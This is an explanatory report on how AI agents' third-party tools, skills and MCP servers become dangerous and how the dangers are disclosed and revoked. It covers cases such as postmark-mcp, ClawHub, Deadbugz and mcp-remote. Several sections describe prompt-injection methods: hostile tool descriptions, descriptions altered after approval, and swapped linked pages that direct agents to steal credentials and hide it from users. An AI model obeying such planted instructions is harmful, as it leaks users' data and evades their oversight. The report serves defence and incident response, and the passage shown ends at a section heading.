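# Incident response when a tool or service that an AI agent depends on becomes dangerous

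## The tools an AI agent depends on and the parties that supply them

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop so that the model can take actions as well as answer questions. The model reads a task, chooses an action, receives the result and chooses the next action. Many of these actions use tools that third parties write and run. A tool can become dangerous because it contains a flaw, because an attacker takes over its maintainer's account, or because the maintainer deliberately turns it against its users. Somebody then has to notice the problem, warn the people whose agents use the tool, and stop the agents from using it.

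Ordinary software already has institutions for handling dangerous flaws. Researchers report flaws to vendors, the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures programme (CVE) gives each publicly known flaw a shared identifier, and public databases carry machine-readable warnings. Physical goods have product recalls. Agent tools are software too, and Liu (2026), in the United Nations University report *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness*, urges regulators to treat them as part of the software supply chain. That seems right, but the way an agent handles a tool creates two differences from ordinary code libraries that make these existing practices harder to apply.

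### The parts of an agent

The model takes in text and produces text. It cannot send an email or open a file itself. It can only output a structured request for an action, which other software has to carry out.

The scaffold is the software around the model. It loads the tools, assembles the text that the model reads, passes on the model's requests and enforces permissions. Claude Code, a coding product from the AI company Anthropic, is one example, and the code editor Cursor contains another. Terminology varies. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) reserves "scaffolding" for the instructions and tool descriptions and "harness" for the loop that runs the model, but acknowledges that many products use "harness" for everything except the model. Protocol documents use "host", with a "client" inside it for each connection. All of these terms refer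 to the scaffold or parts of it.

A tool is a function that the model can request, such as a web search or a database query. Many third-party tools reach agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic created and later gave to a foundation under the Linux Foundation (Anthropic, *Trustworthy agents in practice*). In July 2026, Model Context Protocol (2026) reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of MCP's main developer kits.

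An MCP server is a program that offers tools over MCP. A local MCP server is often a small program on the user's laptop, which the scaffold starts and communicates with directly. A remote MCP server runs on someone else's machines, and the scaffold reaches it over the web. According to Model Context Protocol, local servers typically serve a single client and remote ones many.

Agents also depend on skills and plugins. A skill is a folder of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, for doing a task. According to Agent Skills, the site for the format, an agent loads skills in three stages. It starts with only each skill's name and description, reads the full instructions when a task matches, and then follows them, running any bundled code it needs. A plugin combines several components into one installation. In Claude Code, a single plugin can add skills, MCP servers and hooks, which are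 commands that run automatically at set points.

People find tools, skills and plugins in a catalogue called a registry. A registry attached to one product is usually called a marketplace. Any third-party tool, skill or plugin that an agent needs for its work is a dependency.

### A mail tool, from listing to result

Letterbox, an invented company, publishes a tool for sending email. It offers the tool as a package that runs on the customer's computer and as a hosted service at Letterbox's own web address. An accounting firm runs an agent for its staff, and a bookkeeper there wants the agent to chase a late payment.

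Letterbox first has to make the tool findable, so it uploads the package to npm, the main public store of JavaScript code (PyPI does the same job for Python), and then files a record with a tool registry. Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry* explains that a record in the official registry holds no code, only the server's name, a pointer to the npm package or the web address, and instructions for running it. Marketplaces copy these records into their own catalogues. Li and Gao (2025), in *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol Ecosystem*, collected 67,057 servers from six public registries.

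Next the firm connects the tool by adding a few lines to the scaffold's configuration file. The lines for the package give a command that launches the program, while the hosted service needs only a web address.

The scaffold now asks Letterbox what it offers, with a message named `tools/list`, and gets back a definition like this one:

```json
{
  "name": "send_email",
  "description": "Sends an email from the user's account.",
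  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "to": { "type": "string" },
      "subject": { "type": "string" },
      "body": { "type": "string" }
    },
    "required": ["to", "body"]
  }
}
```

The scaffold puts this definition into the model's context, the text the model reads before each step. The context also holds the scaffold's instructions, the conversation so far, and the definitions of every other tool the firm has connected. Letterbox wrote the description, which the model reads word for word.

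The bookkeeper types a request to remind a customer, Northgate, about invoice 1042. The model matches the request against the descriptions, settles on `send_email` and fills in the arguments. The scaffold turns the model's output into a call:

```json
{
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "send_email",
    "arguments": {
      "to": "accounts@northgate.example",
      "subject": "Invoice 1042",
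      "body": "Payment for invoice 1042 was due on Friday."
    }
  }
}
```

Before sending a tool call, the scaffold may ask the bookkeeper to approve it. Li and Gao studied four scaffolds (Cursor, Windsurf, Claude Desktop and Cline) and describe approval as the default, with an automatic mode for people who tire of the prompts. They also found that scaffolds did not independently verify the calls that models returned. A scaffold would try to run a tool that no longer existed because the tool's name was still in the conversation history.

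The call needs authority to use the bookkeeper's mailbox, and the two forms of Letterbox get it differently. Under Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), local servers take their credentials from the environment, meaning settings on the machine, so the Letterbox package reads a mailbox key from the bookkeeper's computer. With the hosted service, the bookkeeper signs in once through a browser. The scaffold then receives an access token and attaches it to every request, so the model doesn't need to see the token.

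The standard also forbids a server from passing on a received token to another service. Hosted Letterbox therefore needs a second credential of its own to access the mailbox. If the firm later deletes Letterbox from the scaffold, the second credential stays on Letterbox's machines and works until someone revokes it.

Letterbox sends the email and returns a result, perhaps a line of text confirming delivery. The scaffold adds the result to the context, and the model reads it and either replies to the bookkeeper or requests another tool call.

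### What each party can see and switch off

Seven parties had a hand in that email. Their powers follow from where each one sits in the chain.

| Party | In the example | What it can see | What it can switch off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool publisher | Letterbox | Every call to the hosted service; calls to the package only if its code reports back | The hosted service, for all customers at once; no installed copy of the package, unless the code has a remote switch |
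| Package registry | npm | The package's code and download counts | New downloads |
| Tool registry | The official MCP Registry or a marketplace | The record that Letterbox filed | The listing |
| Scaffold maker | The company whose product the firm runs | Whatever the product reports back to it | The tool in its customers' scaffolds, if it has built a means to do so |
| Model developer | The company whose model the firm uses | The full context, if it runs the model on its own machines | Access to the model; it may also be able to filter or refuse particular calls |
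| Deployer | The accounting firm | Its own configuration, logs and network traffic | The tool in its own agents, the network route to Letterbox, and credentials under its control |
| User | The bookkeeper | The conversation and any approval prompts | A single call, or the tool in personal settings if the firm permits |

One party can hold several of these roles. Anthropic develops models, makes a scaffold and runs a plugin marketplace, and a programmer working alone is both deployer and user. The provider that hosts the bookkeeper's mailbox is an eighth party, just outside the chain. It never deals with the agent, but it can cancel the credential that makes Letterbox dangerous.

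The publisher of a remote tool can shut it off faster than anyone else, but the publisher may be the attacker or may have lost control of its machines to one. A registry can remove a package or listing, which keeps new customers away but does not by itself protect firms that have already connected the tool.

The parties also differ in how much they can see. Under the design in Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), the full conversation stays with the scaffold, and each server should receive only the information it needs and should not be able to see into other servers. Letterbox should see the email to Northgate but nothing about the firm's payroll database, while the scaffold handles both. The scaffold is therefore the best place to notice that `send_email` has started to behave oddly, but the record may be on the firm's own machines, where the scaffold's maker cannot read it.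 The firm can read the record but may have nobody checking it.

Users have finer controls than the table suggests. In Anthropic's Claude apps, a person can set each action to run freely, need approval, or stay blocked, so the bookkeeper could let the agent read a calendar but still approve every outgoing email. Employers can remove some of this choice. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code users cannot disable or uninstall a plugin that their organisation installed through managed settings. This keeps a required security plugin in place, but it would also keep a bad plugin in place until an administrator acts.

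### Two differences from a software library

A program that uses an ordinary library holds a copy of it. The code in version 1.0.0 of the Letterbox package stays the same, and to change anything the supplier has to publish version 1.0.1 and wait for customers to install it. A warning can therefore name the affected versions. A careful firm can also pin the package, which means using only one exact version that someone has reviewed.

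The firm cannot pin a version of the hosted service, because its configuration holds a web address and Letterbox can replace the program behind that address at any time. The official registry fixes the record for each published version, as Model Context Protocol notes, but a remote server's record contains an address rather than the code. The tool's behaviour can therefore change completely while the record stays the same and remains accurate.

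The protocol provides only partial notice of such changes. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) allows a server's set of tools to change over time. It recommends, but does not require, that servers supporting change notices send them to subscribed scaffolds. A new tool or a rewritten description might trigger a notice. But if Letterbox quietly began copying every email to a second address, the definition of `send_email` need not change, so there might be no change to the tool list for a notice to report.

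Programs that call web services have long had this problem too. The distinction between local and remote tools is not perfectly clear, because a launch command that names no version can fetch a newer package than the one the firm tested, and plugins can update themselves. Claude Code turns automatic updates on for most of Anthropic's own marketplaces and leaves them off for third-party ones.

The second difference, which has less precedent, is that a tool's description affects how the agent behaves. The description goes into the model's context, and models act on what is there, whereas a library's documentation has no effect on the program that uses the library. Suppose Letterbox's description included an instruction to read the file of saved passwords before each message and paste its contents into the body. The model would put the passwords in the email, and `send_email` would send them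 even if its code were flawless.

Li and Gao found that hostile descriptions could steer models into using tools and arguments the attacker chose, and into reading credential files. They ran each experiment five times for every pairing of scaffold and model, which is enough to show that the attack can work, but they make no claim about how often it succeeds. They tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. These are all old now, and newer models may well resist more of these attempts. Anthropic trains its models to recognise planted instructions and monitors live traffic for them, but says that its combined safeguards are no guarantee.

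Hostile text also appeared rare in Li and Gao's search. Their screening program flagged 18 servers with suspicious or vulnerable descriptions, compared with 833 with exploitable flaws in their code. Some of that gap may exist because malicious sentences are harder to recognise than known types of coding error.

The isolation between servers does not help much here, because the model reads all their descriptions in one context. A sentence in Letterbox's description can influence how the model uses the payroll database, which comes from a different, honest publisher. Tool results can also contain instructions. A skill consists of instructions, and Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) advises people to read the files of any skill from a less trusted source before using it.

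MCP lets publishers label their own tools, for example as read-only or destructive, and a scaffold can use the labels to decide when to ask for approval. But a post by Model Context Protocol (2026) warns that a tool labelled read-only may still delete files, and recommends that anyone who needs a guarantee rely on network controls or on sandboxing, which confines a program to a restricted space. The post also argues that a tool's risk depends on what else is in the session. On its own, `send_email` can do little harm because it receives no sensitive data. If the session also includes a payroll database and a web browser, an attacker's instructions on a web page could cause the agent to email salary data outside the firm.

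### Disclosure, advisory, revocation and recall

Four terms describe the response when a dependency becomes dangerous. Disclosure means telling others about the danger, often first in private to whoever can fix it and later in public. An advisory is a published record of which versions of a product the danger affects and what people should do about it. Revocation is any act that stops agents from using a dependency they were previously allowed to use, such as npm withdrawing the Letterbox package or the accounting firm blocking the web address. A recall combines revocation with notice to the users, a remedy for them, and a check that the remedy was applied. For Letterbox, that check would include making sure that someone had cancelled the mailbox credential.

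## How a tool becomes dangerous

Suppose the accounting firm learns that a stranger is receiving copies of its emails through Letterbox. If Letterbox's programmers made a mistake, the firm should install the corrected version as soon as it appears, but if Letterbox itself is stealing the emails, the firm should not install its next version.

The table separates six dangers by cause. A repository is the online store, often on the site GitHub, where a project keeps its files.

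| Danger | What has happened | First remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed tool | An honest publisher made a mistake that an attacker can exploit | Install the corrected version |
| Malicious tool | The publisher built the tool to do harm | Remove every version |
| Turned tool | The publisher added harmful behaviour to a tool that had worked properly | Remove it, and check the publisher's other tools |
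| Hijacked tool | An outsider took control of an honest publisher's repository or account | Stop updates and return to a version from before the takeover |
| Tool with changing content | Text or code that the tool supplies from elsewhere changed after review, with no new version | Block the address that supplies it |
| Leaking service | A fault in a hosted service shows customers' data to the wrong people, without any attack | Take the service offline, repair it and tell the customers |

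These dangers overlap, and people often have to act before they know which one they face. Most of the numbers below come from companies that sell protection against such attacks. These companies do much of the investigation, but large numbers help them sell, so it matters how they counted.

### Flawed tools

Programmers make the same mistakes in agent tools as in other software. Adversa AI's *Top MCP security resources* (2026) lists three flaws in MCP servers from August 2026, none specific to any model. One was a path traversal flaw. The server did not check the file names it received, so anyone with a login could read arbitrary files, including those outside the folder it was meant to serve. Another was a settings tool that returned an access token for a cluster of machines.

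A login requirement gives less protection here than in an ordinary service, because an agent may hold the login. An outsider without a login can plant instructions on a web page and hope that an agent reads them and sends the damaging request.

Flaws are probably the most common of the six dangers. Li and Gao's survey found far more servers with exploitable code than with suspicious descriptions. Flaws are also the easiest to deal with, since an honest publisher wants to fix the tool and has no reason to hide which versions are affected. Customers install the new version if the tool is a package, while the publisher of a hosted service replaces the program for them. No fix arrives if nobody is left to write the patch, as with abandoned MCP servers.

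### Malicious tools: the ClawHub campaign

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people run on their own computers, and ClawHub is the community marketplace for its skills. SkillSafe's *ClawHavoc*, a vendor's account of a campaign to plant malicious skills there, dates the first ones to 27 January 2026. The security firm Koi (2026) found 341 malicious skills when the marketplace held 2,857 in total. By 16 February Koi had found 824, but ClawHub had grown to more than 10,700 skills, so the malicious share had fallen from about 12% to about 8%. Some of the newer malicious skills were disguised as security scanners.

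Some of these skills delivered ordinary malware. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reports that Trend Micro confirmed skills on ClawHub that installed a program for stealing data from Apple computers. Other skills caused harm through their written instructions. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) describes a campaign of more than 30 malicious skills that month, aimed at users of Claude Code and OpenClaw. Many relied on prompt injection, meaning text written to make a model act against its user's wishes. Scanners that look for malicious code often miss prompt injection because it is written in ordinary prose.

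Firms disagree widely about how much of ClawHub was malicious. Bitdefender estimated that about 17% of the skills it analysed in the first weeks were malicious, according to Unit 42. The security company Snyk scanned 3,984 skills and confirmed 76 of them, about 2%, as malicious after human review. Snyk also found critical security issues in 534 skills, and counting all of those as malicious would make its figure seven times as high.

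The firms' counts differ partly because they sampled a fast-growing marketplace on different days and used different tools. The Hacker News (2026) cites research in which skill scanners often disagreed because each judged a skill without checking its external links or later changes. Snyk's 76 is probably the most reliable minimum for the skills it examined. All of these figures count skills, so they don't measure how many people installed one or were harmed.

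A malicious tool has no safe version to go back to. The marketplace has to remove the listing and check the account's other uploads, and anyone who ran the skill should assume that the attacker had access to everything the agent could reach. Removing one listing may not remove the tool everywhere. Island's *AgentBaiting* (2026) traced more than 800 malicious repositories that posed as skills or MCP servers, in a wave that peaked in April 2026. Together they appeared more than 600 times across public registries and catalogues, each of which would have had to remove its own listings.

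### Turned tools: postmark-mcp

Postmark, a service that delivers email for other companies, kept its MCP server on GitHub but had not published it on npm. On 15 September 2025, someone using the npm account "phanpak" uploaded a copy to npm under the name `postmark-mcp`.

By Koi's count, the first fifteen versions of the copy did only what they claimed. Version 1.0.16, released on 17 September, added one line that blind-copied every outgoing email to the developer's own address. Koi called it the first malicious MCP server seen in real use.

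Snyk's *Malicious MCP Server on npm postmark-mcp Harvests Emails* (2025) dates the first version to 15 September and the last, 1.0.18, to 17 September, so the clean releases covered about two days. This does not fit very well with Koi's description of the pattern, in which a tool can be legitimate "for months" before it turns malicious.

Accounts differ on whether `postmark-mcp` was ever a good tool. Postmark describes an impostor who used fifteen versions to build trust, which would make the package malicious from the beginning. Koi allows that an honest developer may have turned malicious later. A classification for emergencies has to rest on what people can check, and outsiders can't check what the developer intended. They can compare the code, and Snyk found the added line in version 1.0.18 but not in 1.0.15, so this report classifies `postmark-mcp` as a turned tool.

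The agent had almost no chance of noticing the theft. In the code that Snyk published, the tool's definition has fields for a recipient, a subject and a body, but none for a blind copy. The program added the extra address after the model had made its call, so even a careful user who approved every message would have seen nothing wrong. The program then returned the usual confirmation, with the correct recipient and subject.

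The package sent its mail through each customer's real Postmark account and left a trace there, so Koi, Snyk and Postmark all told users to search their email logs.

#### Why deleting the package did not stop it

Koi wrote to the developer, who did not reply but deleted the package from npm. Snyk found it gone on 25 September. Koi published its report the same day, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious AI Agent Server Reportedly Steals Emails*.

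The deletion prevented new downloads from npm but did not help people who already had the package. Their scaffolds started a copy stored on their own computers, which sent mail through Postmark without needing npm. Snyk warned that installed copies would keep running until somebody uninstalled them and updated the configuration. A user who looked for the package on npm would have found it missing, with no explanation.

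Cancelling the Postmark credential would have stopped the copies even on a forgotten computer, since the package could not send anything without it. Snyk advised customers to replace these credentials and to block the attacker's domain at the edge of their networks. The block would probably not have stopped the copies, because Postmark's servers sent them.

Uninstalling the package could not recover emails that had already gone out. Some might have contained passwords or password reset links, so users also had to replace any credentials they had sent by email.

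The public record of the incident shows how this differs from a flaw. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), published on 26 September in an open database of software dangers, lists the package as affected from version 1.0.16 and gives no fixed version. Users could in theory have gone back to 1.0.15, which lacked the added line, but they would still have been trusting the same publisher. Snyk suggested that users also consider removing the 31 other packages from that account.

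#### How many people lost email

The victim figures originally come from Koi, which calls them a guess. Koi started from 1,500 downloads a week and assumed that 20% were in active use, which gave 300 organisations. It then assumed that each organisation sent 10 to 50 emails a day, which gave 3,000 to 15,000 stolen emails a day. The Hacker News (2025) reported 1,643 downloads over the package's whole life.

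Even the starting figure may contain few real users. For *Download pumping*, published in May 2026, the security company Tenable uploaded test packages to npm and counted the downloads. Each new version drew about 135 to 158 downloads from mirrors, scanners and other automated systems. `postmark-mcp` had about eighteen versions. At the low end of that range, automated systems alone would have produced about 2,400 downloads, more than the package ever had.

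300 looks more like a high guess than a cautious one, and neither Koi nor Snyk names an affected organisation. Some users may still have lost email, because the rate may have been lower in 2025 and even a few real installations could do a lot of damage.

#### The same method a year later

In August 2026 Zenity Labs, another security firm, described a similar campaign on skills.sh, a skill registry run by the cloud company Vercel. According to The Next Web's *Malicious AI ‘skills’ turned agents into credential thieves, at scale*, attackers cloned real skills under similar names, waited for downloads to accumulate and then made the clones steal credentials. One family passed 1.7 million installs, though Zenity stressed that this figure counted downloads, not victims.

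Vercel and Microsoft removed the malicious skills, but TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* notes that users still had to remove installed copies by hand.

Tools that become dangerous through an update are hard to avoid, because people have good reasons to install updates. On one skills platform that Orca Security examined, the update command updated every installed skill at once, so a user could not install a fix for one skill without also installing any changes to the others, harmful or not.

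Tenable recommends waiting three or four days before adopting any new version, reasoning that security firms usually find malicious packages within a couple of days. The advice is sensible, but it would not have been enough here, because the malicious `postmark-mcp` had been out for eight days when Koi published its report.

### Hijacked tools

An attacker can also take over a tool that already has users. Marketplaces often list a skill by the address of its repository, so the listing is safe only while the maintainer controls that address. An attacker may obtain the maintainer's password or claim an account name that the maintainer has abandoned. The attacker can then change what the skill contains while its name and marketplace listing stay the same.

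The largest figures for this danger come from AIR Security, a start-up that sells a firewall for agents. *Plugin4Shell*, which AIR published in September 2026, summarises the company's earlier research on takeovers of the repositories behind skills. AIR counts 925 hijacked skills that were already in use and 134,000 affected agents.

AIR presents this as a demonstration, so the 134,000 is best read as an estimate of how many agents an attacker could have reached. The estimate is AIR's own, and the company has a commercial interest in the problem looking large. *AI Agent Firewall Startup AIR Security Emerges From Stealth With $50 Million* (Townsend, 2026) reports that AIR launched publicly that same month with a product that checks skills, plugins and MCP servers.

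Unlike the maintainer of a turned tool, the maintainer of a hijacked one is also a victim, and can help recover the account, say when the takeover happened and warn users. Versions released before the takeover should still be sound, and a firm that pinned one should be safe if its scaffold actually installs the pinned version. Plugin4Shell showed that four major coding agents could fail to do this.

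Attackers can take over a hosted service in a similar way, or steal only the credentials it holds for its customers, as happened with the Drift tokens in 2025. Reverting to an older version doesn't help when credentials are stolen, because the attackers already have them.

### Tools whose content changes after review

A firm can review a skill and pin it, and its agent can still follow instructions that nobody has reviewed. AIR demonstrated this in a test it described in June 2026.

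AIR wrote a skill called `brand-landingpage` that offered to build a web page with Stitch, Google's design tool. It submitted the skill to a marketplace repository on GitHub that held 156 skills and had about 36,000 stars, the site's mark of approval from users. The maintainers accepted it after a few days. The company then advertised the skill on Instagram to marketers and designers.

The skill directed the agent to setup documentation on a domain that AIR controlled but whose name suggested Stitch. At first the link led to Google's genuine documentation, and every scanner AIR tried rated the skill safe. Once people had installed the skill, AIR replaced the page with instructions to download and run a script. The script only reported the user's email address to AIR, but the same route could have delivered something worse.

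AIR says it reached about 26,000 agents, some of them on corporate accounts. The Hacker News points out that nobody outside the company has confirmed this, and that AIR was about to launch its own skill marketplace. The claim about the method is better supported. Three weeks earlier, the security firm Trail of Bits had bypassed several of the same scanners, and Anthropic had already warned in its documentation that skills that fetch outside pages are risky because those pages can change.

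In *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*, Hoppe (2026), a developer who examined the evidence independently, found the skill's file still available on GitHub three months after AIR's report. The file contained nothing malicious. It told the agent to treat the linked documentation as authoritative, install what was missing and spare the user the technical details. Hoppe observes that an honest author would write much the same instructions for a new tool, and that only the address of the linked documentation was wrong.

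That makes the file very hard to judge, even by reading it carefully. It also means the danger depends on who holds the domain. If AIR lets the registration lapse, the next owner could write instructions for every agent that still has the skill.

#### Deadbugz

In August 2026 the company Pillar Security found somebody trying to spread an MCP server with delayed instructions. *Deadbugz* (Fogel, 2026) describes how the server offered two harmless tools, one for formatting text and one for summarising it, and counted each client's tool calls. After the third call it sent back different tool descriptions, which directed the agent to look for passwords and cloud credentials and to hide this from the user. A reviewer who tried each tool once would have seen only the harmless descriptions.

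The operator's attempts to spread the server seem to have gone badly. On 10 August, one GitHub account proposed changes to 23 unrelated projects in 74 minutes. Most of the proposals would have added the server's address to a project's configuration. When Fogel checked, 19 proposals had been closed, four were still open, and GitHub showed none as merged. Deadbugz is good evidence that somebody tried this method, but Fogel does not identify any victims.

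Deadbugz is a malicious tool whose publisher was hostile throughout. The server's program stayed the same while the text it sent to agents changed, so a warning listing bad version numbers would have been useless. Fogel advises firms to block the server's web address.

Fogel also recommends that scaffolds record a fingerprint of each tool's definition when the user approves it, and ask for approval again if the definition changes. This should catch the altered descriptions in Deadbugz, but it would have missed AIR's skill, whose own text never changed. A scaffold could fingerprint the linked page as well, but documentation often changes for good reasons, and users would soon approve changes without reading them.

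*Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu et al., 2026) traces part of the problem to the design of skills, in which a single approval gives lasting trust, and argues that incremental defences alone cannot fix this. That seems right for skills that take their instructions from outside pages. A firm can copy the pages it has reviewed and point the skill at those copies, but then the skill no longer depends on outside content.

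### Leaking services: Asana

Asana, which makes project management software, released an MCP server in May 2025 so that customers' agents could read and update their tasks. On 4 June it discovered a fault that could show one organisation's data to users from another. Asana took the server offline and restored it on 17 June. It estimated that the fault could have exposed data from about 1,000 customers, though the number whose data somebody actually saw may be much smaller.

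A customer's agent could have made an ordinary request and received another company's information in the reply. No attacker was involved, and the customers' agents had done nothing unusual.

In one respect this is the easiest of the six dangers to stop, because Asana ran the only copy of the server and could cut off every customer at once, without waiting for anyone to install an update. Customers had no earlier version to go back to and could do little except disconnect.

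In this kind of incident, the repair is only a small part of the response. Switching off Asana's server could not retrieve the data it had already sent. Another company's data might remain in an agent's conversation history, in a log or in a document the agent had written. Asana had to tell its customers what the fault could have exposed, and customers who had used the server had to check whether they were holding another company's data.

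### Two hard cases

Some tools are safe alone but dangerous in combination, such as `send_email`, a payroll database and a web browser. All three work as they should, so none of the six definitions fits. The publishers have no mistake to correct, and a warning against `send_email` would be wrong for everyone who uses it without a payroll database. The danger comes from the firm's configuration, which the firm can fix by giving the payroll work to a separate agent.

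Fogel recounts an April 2025 demonstration by Invariant Labs, a security research company. A harmless-looking tool changed its description after approval and steered the agent into sending out the user's chat history through a trusted WhatsApp tool. In a firm hit by this attack, the logs would show WhatsApp sending the messages, and a hurried responder might revoke the WhatsApp tool instead of the malicious one.

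The tool with the altered description would still be dangerous if it were moved to an agent with different tools, because its description is written to misdirect the model. The WhatsApp tool, if moved the same way, would go back to being an ordinary messaging tool.

The other hard case is a tool that does only what it is advertised to do but has too much access. Suppose Letterbox requests permission to read and delete the whole mailbox, although it only needs to send mail. The tool is flawed because it could do its job with less access, and the remedy is a version that requests less, together with a narrower credential. A backup tool, however, may need to read everything. In that case the tool isn't flawed, and the firm has to decide whether a backup is worth the risk.

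Excess access is harder to distinguish from danger in skills, because developers often do not choose how much access their skills get. Snyk notes that a skill inherits all the permissions of the agent that loads it, and Unit 42 describes a malicious skill as having complete control of the agent's identity. If excess access alone made a tool dangerous, nearly every skill would count as dangerous, and the term would be no use in an emergency.

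Access is better treated as a measure of how bad any of the six dangers would be. Snyk's scanner, for instance, reports direct access to money as a medium risk, and even an honest payments skill would trigger that finding. The finding doesn't justify revoking the skill, but it is a good reason to deal with that skill first if its repository gets a new owner.

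## Reporting a dangerous tool and giving the flaw a CVE number

Suppose a researcher discovers that the Letterbox package passes each email's subject line to the computer's command line without checking it. An attacker could then run a program on the bookkeeper's computer by sending an email with the right characters in the subject line. If the researcher posts this publicly, attackers learn about the flaw at the same time as Letterbox's publisher. The usual alternative is coordinated disclosure, in which the researcher tells the publisher privately and allows time for a fix before publishing the details.

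### From private report to publication

The researcher first needs to find someone at Letterbox who can take the report. Well-organised publishers name a security contact, often in a SECURITY.md file in the tool's repository, and GitHub lets maintainers accept private reports through the site. A useful report gives the affected versions and the steps to reproduce the flaw. At a CVE Program (2026) forum on 30 July, speakers for open-source projects also asked for short reports with a working demonstration and, where possible, a proposed patch.

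Letterbox then confirms the flaw, disputes it or asks for more evidence. If Letterbox confirms it, the company and the researcher agree on an embargo, a period in which neither publishes anything about the flaw while Letterbox writes and tests a corrected version. Ninety days is a common limit. When the new version is ready, Letterbox releases it with an advisory, and the researcher publishes the technical details. Attackers read advisories too, so customers who put off the update are in more danger than they were during the embargo.

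Some publishers never reply. The researcher can try another contact, or ask a coordinator such as CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, to approach the publisher. If the embargo ends without a fix, the researcher normally publishes the flaw anyway. That helps attackers, but it also lets customers disconnect the tool, and the deadline gives the publisher a reason to answer. Researchers may worry about being sued or prosecuted. According to CPO Magazine, disclosure guidelines recommend that organisations promise not to use hacking laws against people who act in good faith.

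All of this assumes an honest publisher. If Letterbox itself were stealing the emails, a private report would warn the thief, and an embargo would allow ninety more days of theft. When Koi wrote to the developer of `postmark-mcp`, the developer deleted the package and never replied. A report about a malicious tool should go to the registry first and to the public soon afterwards.

### Who assigns the number

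The Letterbox flaw also needs a shared name, because Letterbox, the researcher and the makers of security scanners may all describe it differently, and the accounting firm has to know that they mean the same flaw. A CVE identifier consists of a year and a serial number. Each identifier has a public record that names at least one product, gives the type of flaw and links to a public source.

CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) assign the identifiers. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026), there were 502 of them at the end of March. Many are software suppliers that number flaws in their own products. Others are research companies, open-source foundations or national response teams. Each CNA may assign identifiers only within its published scope. Two kinds of organisation sit above the CNAs. Roots supervise them and settle disputes,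 and CNAs of last resort handle flaws that nobody else covers. MITRE, the non-profit organisation that runs the programme, is a CNA of last resort, but it does not handle flaws that belong to another branch of the hierarchy, such as CISA's.

Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since 25 August, the CNA whose scope fits best, often the supplier, gets the first chance to assign a CVE number. If the flaw is public and that CNA refuses or doesn't respond within 72 hours, a Root must decide whether the flaw is a vulnerability. If it is, the Root must have another CNA assign a number within 72 hours of learning of the refusal. If everyone follows the rules, a public flaw should therefore have a number in about six days, even if the supplier doesn't cooperate.

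No such deadline applies while a flaw is still private. A CNA can reserve a number during the embargo so that the supplier and the finder can use it in everything they publish later. After making the number public, the CNA should publish the full record within 24 hours and must do so within 72.

The August revision also requires a CNA to offer some way to request a CVE number without accepting terms that would restrict publication. Otherwise, the CNA loses its right to be first to assign the number.

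### The worked case: mcp-remote

Early scaffolds could often connect only to local MCP servers. A small open-source program, `mcp-remote`, let them use remote servers by running on the user's computer and relaying messages. JFrog, a software security company, found a flaw in the program. *Critical RCE Vulnerability in mcp-remote* (JFrog, 2025) describes how a hostile server could use the flaw to take over the user's computer.

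The user adds the server's web address to the scaffold's configuration. On first contact, the server asks the user to sign in and supplies the address of a login page, which `mcp-remote` tries to open in a browser. A hostile server can instead supply an address with commands hidden inside it. On Windows, `mcp-remote` passed this address to PowerShell, a command interpreter, which ran the commands. JFrog got full control over the commands on Windows, while on Mac and Linux it could start programs but had less control over what they did.

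The attack happens while the scaffold is connecting, before the model has chosen any tool, so a better model would have made no difference.

In the official record, the CVE Program's *OS command injection in mcp-remote when connecting to untrusted MCP servers* (2025), the dates run as follows:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 23 June 2025 | JFrog, acting as a CNA, reserves CVE-2025-6514 |
| 9 July 2025, 12:41 UTC | JFrog publishes the record, with a severity of 9.6 out of 10 |
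| 9 July 2025, 13:05 UTC | CISA adds its assessment: no known exploitation, but total control of the machine if an attack succeeds |

JFrog published its technical account the same day. The company thanks the main maintainer, Glen Maddern, for a prompt fix but doesn't give the date of its private report or of the fix, so the sixteen days between the CVE number's reservation and its publication don't measure how long the fix took.

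The CVE record lists versions 0.0.5 to 0.1.15 as affected. JFrog told users to install 0.1.16 or, if they could not update, to connect only to servers they trusted and to use an encrypted connection. Without encryption, an attacker on the same office network could impersonate a trusted server.

CVE-2025-6514 identifies the flaw in `mcp-remote` but not the servers that might exploit it. A firm that looked up a hostile server in the CVE list would probably find nothing.

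### Which dangers qualify

The rules define a vulnerability as one or more weaknesses in a product that somebody can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability, for example by leaking secrets, changing data without permission or stopping a system from working. The definition also covers conditions that allow "the violation of an explicit or implicit security policy". Letterbox's unchecked subject line and the `mcp-remote` flaw both qualify easily.

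Flaws in hosted services also qualify for CVE numbers. A CNA must not decide whether to assign a number based solely on the type of technology, and the rules list cloud services and artificial intelligence as examples. This principle dates from the 2024 edition of the rules. If every product in a record exists only as a hosted service, the record carries a tag to indicate this, and it can use dates to identify the affected service if there are no version numbers.

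In practice, a publisher has considerable freedom over whether to disclose flaws in its own service. CNAs *should* publish a flaw and give it a CVE number if it could do significant harm or requires other people to act. The publisher of hosted Letterbox could repair a flaw in an afternoon, decide that customers had nothing to do, and publish nothing. Asana could not easily have argued that its customers had nothing to do, because they had to check whether they were holding other companies' data.

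Under the rules, CNAs must not treat "general purpose deliberately malicious code" as a vulnerability, which excludes the hundreds of malicious skills that Koi found on ClawHub. But they may assign a number to a product that somebody has modified to become malicious. This fits a hijacked tool well, since a legitimate product has both safe and unsafe versions. The case of `postmark-mcp` is less clear. Somebody modified Postmark's legitimate server, but the same account published both the clean copies and the malicious ones, so a CNA could reasonably decide either way.

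#### When the maker calls it intended

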